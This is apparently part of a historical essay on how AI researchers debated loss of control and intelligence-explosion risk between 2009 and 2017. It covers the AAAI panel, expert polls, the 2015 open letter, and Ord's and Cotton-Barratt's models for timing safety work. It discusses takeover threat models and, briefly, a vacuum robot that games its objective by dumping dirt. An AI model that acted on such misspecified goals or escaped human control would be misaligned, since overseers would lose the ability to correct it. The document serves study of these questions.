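The sceptics on the panel still wanted research. Members had a "shared sense" that it would be valuable to develop ways of understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted clearer definitions of "intelligence explosion" and the different forms it might take, because technical work could help establish how likely and how dangerous each form was.

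Tambe's subgroup wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and that could pass control to and from people more smoothly. It also discussed malicious software that might learn about a person or an organisation over a long period and then secretly do something harmful. As far as Horvitz and Selman knew, nobody had yet made such software, but the panel recommended research on defences before there was any evidence that criminals were trying to make it.

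Most of this is AI safety research in the broad sense. On criminal misuse, the panel agreed that research should start before the danger appears. Its members could already describe how an attack would work and name fields, such as cryptography and intrusion detection, that might help stop it. Presumably they could not do the same for a superintelligent machine. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later summed up the general feeling as favouring careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action".

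The New York Times gave its readers a rather different impression. Its article began by describing the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" and said they were debating whether to limit some research, though the interim report recommended no limits. Further down, the article explained that the researchers thought HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a long way off, and that they worried more about jobs, crime and robots that could kill autonomously. Mitchell told the newspaper that the meeting had made him want to speak out, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data organisations were collecting. He had arrived thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and he did not say he had changed his mind.

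### The comparison with 1975

Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, a new technique for moving genetic material between organisms. They had halted certain experiments because of possible hazards, and the meeting led to guidelines under which research could continue. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose the same site partly for this association but mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They wanted to show the same social responsibility and produce an equally crisp report.

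Horvitz and Selman thought the resemblance ended there. Biologists in 1975 urgently had to deal with a rapid series of discoveries, under a recent moratorium. But AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers were openly somewhat disappointed by the pace. Horvitz and Selman acknowledged that companies were adopting AI faster and that software toolkits were spreading advanced methods beyond the research community. They also noted that some panellists saw "a perception of urgency by non-experts", and gave Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name as examples.

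The contrast with 1975 holds in at least one respect. The biologists already had the technique, so they could say which experiments to stop, whereas in 2009 nobody could have said which AI experiment to stop to make a takeover less likely.

The slow pace of AI is weaker evidence. It is a reason to expect human-level AI later, but the theory of an intelligence explosion allows for decades of ordinary progress before machines become good enough to improve themselves. Both supporters and critics of the theory could have expected AI to look much as it did in 2009.

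The remark that the alarm came from non-experts is broadly accurate, but Joy and Vinge were computer scientists, and McAllester was on the panel.

Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, gave the newspaper a different reason for acting early. He thought scientists should engage the public before alarm and opposition hardened, as had happened with genetically modified food. This supports the panel's wish to talk to the public soon, whatever its conclusions.

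### Comfort without an argument

Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the rationale for scientists' comfort but did not explain it. They came closest with the remark about slow progress, which they used to explain the difference from 1975. They also gave no date for human-level AI, no probability of losing control, and no estimate of how long safety work would take. The panel had meant to consider timing. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the programme entry for a public briefing in July 2009, still described one subgroup's subject as the nature and timing of disruptive advances. The interim report, a month later, described it as "shorter-term challenges".

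Waiting might have been justified if advanced AI was unlikely enough to arrive early, but readers could not check how likely the panel thought early arrival was, or whether it had considered work that would need to start years in advance.

The request for a better definition makes the advice to reassure the public seem even odder. If researchers needed technical work to find out how likely an intelligence explosion was, it is hard to see how they could already tell people it was unlikely. Perhaps different members wanted the definition and the reassurance. Researchers can also think a vague idea is improbable and still want someone to make it precise, but then they should tell the public that their judgement is informal.

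The New York Times had expected a report later in 2009. A book on the singularity reprinted the interim report in 2012 as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, with an abstract that still said the panel had not issued its final report. The reprint came with two comments. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, argued that people should start by assuming human-level AI was plausible and then ask, for instance, how much time they would have before they could no longer control its development. He wrote that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's comment was much milder. He agreed with some points, especially the importance of better collaboration between people and machines, and thought that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" for help because more and more people would become involved anyway.

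### What the panel could see in 2009

In the panel's defence, its interim report was a summary a few pages long, and the people raising the alarm had not proved their case either. The technology of the time gave little reason to fear a takeover. In the summer of 2009, The New York Times illustrated the state of the art with a robot that could open doors and find an electrical socket to recharge itself. According to Burden and colleagues, neural networks took off only in 2012, when better hardware made it possible to scale them up. Even Arel, who thought a breakthrough might come fairly soon, called deep learning a "niche" of machine learning in his 2012 comment.

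The panel's critics had no better evidence about when human-level AI would arrive. Yudkowsky had written in 2006 that AI was too much in "a state of chaos" for a large research programme on Friendly AI, and his institute's 2010 paper did not claim to be confident that human-level AI would come within decades. They disagreed with the panel mainly about how to respond to this uncertainty. The institute thought that uncertainty and high stakes justified a modest start on safety research, while the panel preferred to work on problems it could already describe.

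It is also unclear whether a bigger programme in 2009 would have produced much of lasting use. The institute's first two proposals, on self-rewriting programs with stable goals and on brain emulation, assumed kinds of AI that did not become the basis of later systems. The work on forecasting and international cooperation depended much less on the kind of AI, as did the aim of the panel's own request for ways to verify what complex systems will do.

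This is a reasonable defence of the decision not to treat loss of control as an emergency, but it gives less support to the plan to tell the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely. AI researchers did not know how to build such a machine, which was also a reason to distrust their estimates of when someone would.

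## 2012 to 2016: famous warnings and a divided field

Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel with Eric Horvitz, recalled that the general feeling in 2009 had been that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Within about five years, he thought, there had been a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers" because progress appeared to be speeding up dramatically.

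He was speaking at a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on Sunday 4 January 2015, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The institute, founded the year before, had invited company researchers and academics to meet economists, lawyers and philosophers, and excluded journalists. Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky, neither of whom had been on the AAAI panel, joined the discussion in Selman's session, as did Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind.

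### What had changed inside the field

Selman's main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work. For decades, researchers had developed methods of reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that some other system would supply a description of the machine's surroundings, but usually none could. Selman said that even Stanley, a driverless car from 2005, drove "blind". Once machines could see and hear, researchers could combine perception with these older methods, which he expected to be a "game changer".

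Much of the improvement came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Selman dated the core ideas to the mid-1980s and said they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He also pointed to large engineering teams, such as the one behind IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and to a level of commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu that was unprecedented in the field.

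He did not claim that human-level AI was close. It was still unknown whether machines could acquire common sense. He gave the example of a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" means the table, but a program had no easy way to tell.

Most of Selman's reasons concern when advanced AI might arrive. But he also said that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks beforehand. If experts could miss a change of this size a few years ahead, they could not count on much notice of the next one. The surprise also counts against starting early, because it is a clear case of what Toby Ord calls nearsightedness.

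"A good fraction" was also only Selman's impression, and because he had helped to organise the conference, he probably spent more time than most with colleagues who took the subject seriously. He saw no consensus about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could ban particular experiments, but he thought AI researchers would find it much harder to restrict techniques such as face recognition, which already existed and had many uses. He preferred to add safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor it as it runs.

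### The Müller and Bostrom poll

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a poll to about 550 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". This is a lower bar than in the later AI Impacts surveys, where machines must beat people at every task.

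Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They were then asked to assume that it would exist at some point and to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The years in the table are medians and the chances of a bad outcome are means.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Bad or extremely bad outcome | Extremely bad alone |
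|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% | 8% |
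| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% | 18% |

The bottom row became the usual summary of the poll, but much of its sample was unusual. About two-thirds of the replies came from participants in conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and many of those at the AGI meetings were committed to building general AI. The most-cited authors are a better guide to mainstream opinion, though only 29 of them answered. They put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five, which is still high for researchers assessing their own field's long-term goal.

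People who thought the subject foolish may have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called even formulating such a questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied, pressed them by email and got three more answers. There was no sign in these answers that people who had not replied expected later dates, but three answers are far too few to tell.

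Comparing the poll with an earlier survey adds very little support for Selman's change of mood. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 50 of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than 50 years. In the new poll, only 4% chose "never" when asked for the year with a 50% chance that machines could do most professions. But that is a much easier target than simulating every aspect of intelligence, and the two audiences were different.

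When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science, 40% chose artificial neural networks, and about a third chose "other method(s) currently completely unknown". Deep learning was already taking off, but this fairly well-informed group had no clear favourite. This less-quoted result bears on whether early safety work would have kept its value, because it would have given safety researchers little help in deciding which kind of system to prepare for.

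Müller and Bostrom concluded that the results were reason enough to study the effects of superintelligence "before it is too late", but they had not asked respondents whether they agreed. Some respondents left comments, collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, and their views varied. Selman called recent successes "both exciting and somewhat concerning". Stuart Russell thought the field needed to take itself seriously and wrote that it was "time to grow up". Stephen Muggleton, another AI researcher, attributed the fear of AI at the time largely to "sales of books and films". Tom Ziemke complained that the questionnaire forced people who doubted such machines were possible to assume they would exist.

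### Four famous warnings

Most people outside the field heard about the risk from three celebrities and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*. In a passage quoted by BioEdge, Bostrom compared people facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb". In May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote in *The Independent* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

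*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) quotes similar remarks by two businessmen. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said that if he had to guess, "our biggest existential threat" was probably AI. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence."

Despite their alarming words, none of the four was predicting disaster within a few years. Bostrom wrote in his book that his argument did not depend on our being "on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence". Gates thought it would take some decades for machine intelligence to become strong enough to worry about. Their case for urgency rested on the size of the danger and the difficulty of the solution, which a reader who saw only the bomb comparison could easily miss.

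### Celebrities against experts

Much of the press treated the warnings as a dispute between famous non-experts and better-informed AI researchers. *Popular Science* ran the headline "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". The website Fusion contrasted Musk and Hawking with Andrew Ng, the Baidu researcher who compared worrying about killer robots with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. On the blog Marginal Revolution, Ramez Naam pointed out that none of the celebrities was an AI researcher and asked what those researchers thought.

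The division was wrong from the start, because one of Hawking's three co-authors was Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against the division more generally in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex in May 2015. He complained that the articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, and he responded with a list of prominent AI researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk from superintelligent machines.

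Alexander's list had ten living researchers, among them Russell, Legg, David McAllester, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton and the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. It also included Alan Turing and I. J. Good, but both had already died, so their views were poor evidence of what researchers thought in 2015.

A list like this can refute the claim that no real AI researcher is worried, as even one good example would, but it can't show how common the worry is. Alexander chose the names because of their views, and someone else could, with the same effort, have listed ten eminent researchers who thought the danger was imaginary.

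The people on Alexander's list also disagreed about urgency. Anyone with strong opinions about a coming singularity could qualify, including Hans Moravec, a roboticist who welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. McAllester thought it prudent to consider how to make AI friendly, but he expected the early stages of AGI to be safe and to leave time to think about the more dangerous stages. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that.

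One reader objected in the comments that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field, just as people who believe in life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that critics could not dismiss researchers as biased and outsiders as ignorant without ruling out everybody, though both criticisms could be true. The better answer is that this selection would make researchers expect AI too soon, but it is less obvious why it would make them afraid of their own work.

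Alexander also claimed that sceptics and believers mostly agreed. He found that both sides opposed panic and bans on AI research, and thought that a few bright people should start on preliminary parts of the problem. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and was probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". He added that there was "quite a bit of time". Horvitz, another supposed sceptic, had told the American broadcaster NPR that the stakes were high enough to justify being proactive even if the chance of such scenarios was small.

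Alexander had good evidence for this, but he overstated what it showed. LeCun's example was the bioethics panels set up in the 1970s and 1980s, before genetic engineering was in wide use. Drafting guidelines, as such panels do, is very different from technical research. Alexander also conceded on Slate Star Codex that there were "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act", which seemed to depend on whether AI might improve too fast for people to respond once trouble began. Most of the argument about urgency is over this question. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, left out this concession and reported that researchers "agree that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

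Researchers' public statements may also not have reflected their private opinions. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades", so sceptics had a professional reason to sound calm. Russell reported that senior people who had never expressed concern publicly were telling him privately that the field should take the issue very seriously, and the sooner the better. Nobody can check his account, and worried researchers were presumably more likely to confide in him.

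### The open letter of January 2015

Four months before Alexander's post, many people on both sides had signed the same letter, which came out of the Puerto Rico conference. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, reported more than 70 signatories on 11 January. They included LeCun and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, as well as Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Horvitz, Selman, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden, all members of the 2009 panel, also signed, as did Martin Rees, who had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the visionary fringe.

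The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) says that AI is progressing steadily and could bring huge benefits, and that it is worth learning how to avoid "potential pitfalls". Its signatories agreed that research on making AI systems robust and beneficial was "both important and timely", and that there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". The text does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control.

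The last clause was the biggest change from earlier decades. The Serbelloni group had thought in 1972 that it was too early, and Yudkowsky's critics had doubted that anyone knew enough to begin. Now several leaders of the field had signed a statement that there was work to do at once.

An accompanying paper gave examples of the work. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided it into short-term and long-term research. The short-term part covered the effects of AI on jobs, legal liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, as well as four technical problems:

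- **Verification:** proving that a system has certain formal properties
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not still behave badly
- **Security:** preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system
- **Control:** keeping meaningful human control once the system is running.

Verification and validity are easy to confuse. Verification proves that an AI system's behaviour will satisfy certain requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. Validity is a separate question, because a system with a correct proof can still cause harm if the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements are wrong. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should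 have been a clean floor. The problem is the same as in Norbert Wiener's bottle factory, and it can occur without advanced intelligence.

In the long-term part, Russell and colleagues argued that additional research was justified if there was a non-negligible probability of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future. One example was research on how to verify systems that repeatedly modify themselves, much the same subject that Yudkowsky's institute had proposed in 2010. They compared the research to home insurance, which makes sense even if the house will probably not burn down. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

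The insurance argument is a good reply to anyone who would wait until danger is probable. It is a weaker reply to the objection that early research may be useless, because an insurer promises to pay, while research has no guaranteed result. The short-term research avoids this objection, since a better way to verify a driverless car is useful whatever happens later. The insurance argument also does not establish how much to spend on research.

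This explains how sceptics and worriers could both sign. A sceptic could support the short-term research and reject the condition attached to the rest, while a worrier could see the short-term work as a start on the larger problem. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, signed although he rejected the usual picture of a runaway chain reaction among machines. He called it "not an accurate depiction of the risks of AI" in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015).

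The number of signatures is much less informative than the names. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported more than 4,000 signatures by 18 January. When *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its editor counted nearly 7,000 signatories, including filmmakers, students and health-care professionals. Funding also followed quickly. Galef (2015) announced in *January 2015 Newsletter* that Musk, who had been at the conference, had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a global research programme. The donation reflected one donor's judgement of urgency.

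### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz had meanwhile arranged for the 2009 panel's questions to be studied over a longer period. In early 2014 he proposed that Stanford University host a century-long study of AI's effects on people and society, with a report every five years. The study launched in December 2014, according to Grosz and Stone's *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018).

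Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed loss of control as a topic. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would help. He also wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and that studies might reduce them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible. This improved on the 2009 panel, which had proposed to reassure the public without giving its reasons. Still, he expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work, for instance in health care, to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had raised.

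The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, appeared in September 2016. It had 17 authors and concentrated on eight parts of city life, such as transport, health care and policing. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", in a passage that Eric Horvitz (2016) later showed on a slide. They noted that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own.

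Journalists welcomed the finding. GeekWire told readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares for at least the next 15 years, and Digital Trends titled its article *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*. Hardly any of the prominent people worried about AI had claimed that the threat was imminent, so the finding did not contradict them. At least five of the report's 17 authors, including Etzioni, had signed the open letter, and the report recommended more funding for research on the security, fairness and social effects of AI.

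Expecting no danger from AI before 2030 is not a reason to wait if the safety work will take more than 14 years.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni thought Bostrom's surveys gave a misleading picture of expert opinion, so he arranged one of his own. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous question to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

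Eighty fellows replied, or 41%.

| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, and the headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

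Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection, which was correct, was that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken the survey himself and ticked "more than 25 years", which Etzioni counted as evidence that he saw no threat. Bostrom's answer would have been counted the same way, since he thought the dates in his own poll put too little weight on late arrival. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change that lie more than 25 years ahead.

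They pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm, and that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of those authors replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. Answers about harm are better evidence than answers about dates, but the sample is small for any claim about what experts believe.

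Dafoe and Russell also called the two polls "entirely consistent", which is roughly right about dates. Half of the most-cited authors thought high-level machine intelligence would not reach even a 50% chance until 2050 or later, so most fellows could be expected to put superintelligence more than 25 years away. The quarter who answered "never" are harder to reconcile with the earlier poll, although Etzioni was asking about a far more capable machine. Dafoe and Russell over-read his poll in the opposite direction when they suggested that the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence "inevitable".

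Etzioni's question allowed each person one answer and no probabilities. A fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would reasonably have ticked "more than 25 years", as would a colleague who saw no chance of it by then. The answers therefore don't separate these two views, which anyone deciding whether to start safety work early needs to distinguish.

Etzioni was hard to describe as an opponent of safety research, because he had signed the open letter and had argued with Daniel Weld, in a passage Russell and colleagues quoted, that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". In a response on 2 November 2016, he apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that claims about AI risk should rest on data, but he did not address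 the complaint that his poll had collected no data about risk.

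## 2014 to 2017: the arguments for starting early and for waiting

Between 2014 and 2017, several writers asked whether anybody could do useful safety work so far ahead of superintelligence. Etzioni and his critics argued mainly about when superintelligence would arrive and whether researchers feared it. Those who wanted to start early did not necessarily have short timelines. Yudkowsky (2015) wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* that being concerned about superintelligence did not mean he thought it would happen soon.

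### Ng, Brooks and the unknown machine

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel who by then worked for the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reason for waiting. In an early 2015 interview with the website Fusion (now Splinter's *The case against killer robots*), he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Colonists there might face overcrowding and deadly pollution in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He made the same comparison a year later, at a conference that Higginbotham (2016) covered in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

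Ng thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which he said was so far away that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. He based this timeline on machine translation. Programs that translated English into Chinese had processed far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This was decent evidence that AI was missing something in 2015, but he could infer little from it about how long the missing ideas would take to find.

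Stuart Russell's asteroid argument was a reply to Ng. *Book Review* (2020) quotes the passage from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which adds that people would start an emergency project at once because they could not say in advance how much time they needed. This answers the claim that the danger is far off, but not the claim that researchers don't yet know what they would be working on, since astronomers would know what they had to deflect.

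Another weakness of Ng's Mars comparison is that it assumes people will see the problem when it comes and still be able to fix it then. A colony fills up over decades, so the colonists could see it happening and build more housing or stop immigration. People who feared an intelligence explosion disputed that AI would allow the same kind of response.

Ng's remark about ignorance is one form of a more general objection, that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing its design. In 2015 Scott Alexander discussed this objection with his readers, using computer hacking as an example. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have told people to keep their punch cards in a locked box so German spies couldn't reach them. Safety work from 2015 might look just as silly to the people who eventually build AGI.

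In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (*MIT Technology Review*, October 2017), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, also wrote that nobody had any real idea how to build AGI. Its properties were "completely unknown", he argued, so people who debated it tended to treat it as magic. He gave the example of showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who could not have guessed that it needed recharging and might have wondered whether it could turn lead into gold.

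Brooks was mainly attacking predictions of disaster, but his article also gives a reason to wait. He did not expect superintelligent machines to take people by surprise, because somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines would come long before any evil superintelligence, and grumpy and annoying ones would come before those. As people gained experience, they would change both the machines and their surroundings.

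These two positions are hard to reconcile. If the properties of AGI are completely unknown, Brooks cannot know that milder versions will come first or that there will be enough time to learn from them. If he can forecast this from how technology usually develops, other people can also reason about some features of AGI in advance. Newton's confusion also counts against complacency, because someone who doesn't know a device's limits cannot know that it is harmless.

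The unknown-design objection would have been true in 1950 and in 1972, and it will stay true until somebody has a design. By then, a team may be close to building the machine. Taken literally, the objection means postponing all safety work until that point, which is sensible only if a long time would still remain before the machine is built. The objection therefore depends on Brooks's forecast of gradual progress.

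### Ord's balance sheet

Toby Ord's July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gave a more careful argument for delay. Ord argued that nearsightedness lowers the value of early work, though he did not claim that such work was useless. He imagined someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulating research mattered more. Ord would not blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thought she had left herself needlessly exposed to bad luck and could have done more good by working later.

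He then gave four reasons for doing some kinds of work early.

The first is course setting, because a movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by turning sooner. Ord's example was a group that trains many specialists for one particular risk when it should be training people who could move between risks.

Self-improvement is also more useful when done early. A person gets more use from a degree earned at 20 than at 50, and an organisation that becomes more efficient, or less likely to collapse, keeps the benefit for as long as it exists.

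The third reason is growth. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, but Ord expected much more from recruitment, because recruits can recruit others. He thought an extra hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. This kind of growth stops once most of the people who are easy to reach have joined, and he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

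The last of the four is serial depth, the number of research steps that have to follow one another. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If safety needs a long sequence of discoveries, even a large group of researchers will be too late if they arrive in the final year. Only this argument directly favours doing the research itself early, but Ord was less sure about it than about the other three. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

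He concluded that preparatory work should come first and most direct work later. Money, skills and political influence hold their value well because people can use them on whatever turns out to matter. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done now had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses are relative to the same baseline, an hour of recruiting in 2014 would have been worth more than a hundred hours of technical research.

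Ord offered no data for either number, and he allowed exceptions. Some early research might show whether a risk was credible, or give the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers. A movement that stayed abstract for too long would also find it hard to keep its members. But in each case he valued the early research for its effect on later work. Nick Bostrom reached a compatible conclusion in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He wrote that it was "still early days" and that the most useful step was to enlarge the tiny field studying how to control a superintelligence.

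Unlike the unknown-design objection, Ord's analysis leads to different advice at different dates, because nearsightedness about a risk fades as the risk approaches. Applying the analysis therefore requires a rough estimate of how close the risk is. Ord took the median dates from Müller and Bostrom's poll and inferred that there were 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI. The same respondents had given a 10% chance that the machines the poll asked about would exist within about ten years. If they arrived that soon, there would be no time to wait for better research tools, and a recruit who started a degree in 2014 would have only a few years to use it.

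### Cotton-Barratt's model

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to work out what this uncertainty implied. Cotton-Barratt began by noting that if AI arrives in 2030, only people already working or about to start can help make it safe, whereas several generations of researchers will have had a chance to help if it arrives in 2080. An extra researcher would be a much larger part of the smaller effort before 2030, and so might make more difference to the result.

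He compared two problems. S is the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI first arrives *soon*, within 20 years (by 2035). L is the same problem if it first arrives *later*, in 20 to 70 years. He left out longer timelines because current work would then probably matter less.

The value of a little extra work on either problem, *v*, is the probability *p* that people will face that problem, multiplied by the chance *m* that the extra work solves it:

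v(S) = p(S) × m(S), and v(L) = p(L) × m(L).

*m* is hard to estimate because nobody knows how hard the problems are. Cotton-Barratt assumed that, with this much uncertainty, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solution might take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, and that the amount needed is equally likely to fall between 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. A total effort of 100 researcher-years then gives a one-third chance of success, 1,000 gives two-thirds and 10,000 gives certainty. Because each tenfold increase adds the same one-third, an extra researcher-year adds less as the total grows, about 0.14 percentage points when the total is 100 and about 0.014 when it is 1,000.

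The slope of a logarithm at *x* is proportional to 1/*x*. So if the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of *r*, the total relevant work done on it before the deadline, one more unit of fully relevant work raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/*r*.

Work done years ahead is not fully relevant, because of nearsightedness. Cotton-Barratt therefore multiplied by *n*, the relevance of a unit of work done now compared with one done when AI has nearly arrived. This makes *m* proportional to *n*/*r*. Dividing the value of work on S by the value of work on L gives

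v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)].

The last fraction is upside down compared with the others because each extra unit of effort is less valuable when the total is larger. A result above 1 favours work aimed at early arrival.

He collected estimates from researchers at his institute. The median ratio of the probability of early arrival to that of later arrival was 0.22, so if AI arrives within the 70 years, there is about an 18% chance that it arrives in the first 20. The median ratio for relevance was 1.5, because people can see a nearer problem more clearly. The median ratio for total effort was 10, because people would have more time to work on the later problem, and the world would be richer. Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was much less likely.

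This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do. Cotton-Barratt thought that was wrong, so he built another model in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. If somebody increases the total so far by 1%, it is still 1% higher at the deadline. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, that extra 1% adds the same chance whether the total is a hundred researcher-years or a million. The benefit of the 1% increase therefore doesn't depend on how much time is left before the deadline.

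What does matter is how easily an extra unit of work raises the existing stock. If *h* is the amount of work anyone has done on a problem so far, one more unit increases it by the fraction 1/*h*, and so

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)].

Relevance no longer appears in the calculation, presumably because the new work and the existing stock are equally nearsighted. Multiplying 0.22 by 3, the median estimate for *h*(L)/*h*(S), gives 0.66. This reverses the answer, so work aimed at later arrival is now about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at earlier arrival.

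The researchers disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The last two rows of this table give the product of all the lowest estimates, the product of all the medians, and the product of all the highest estimates.

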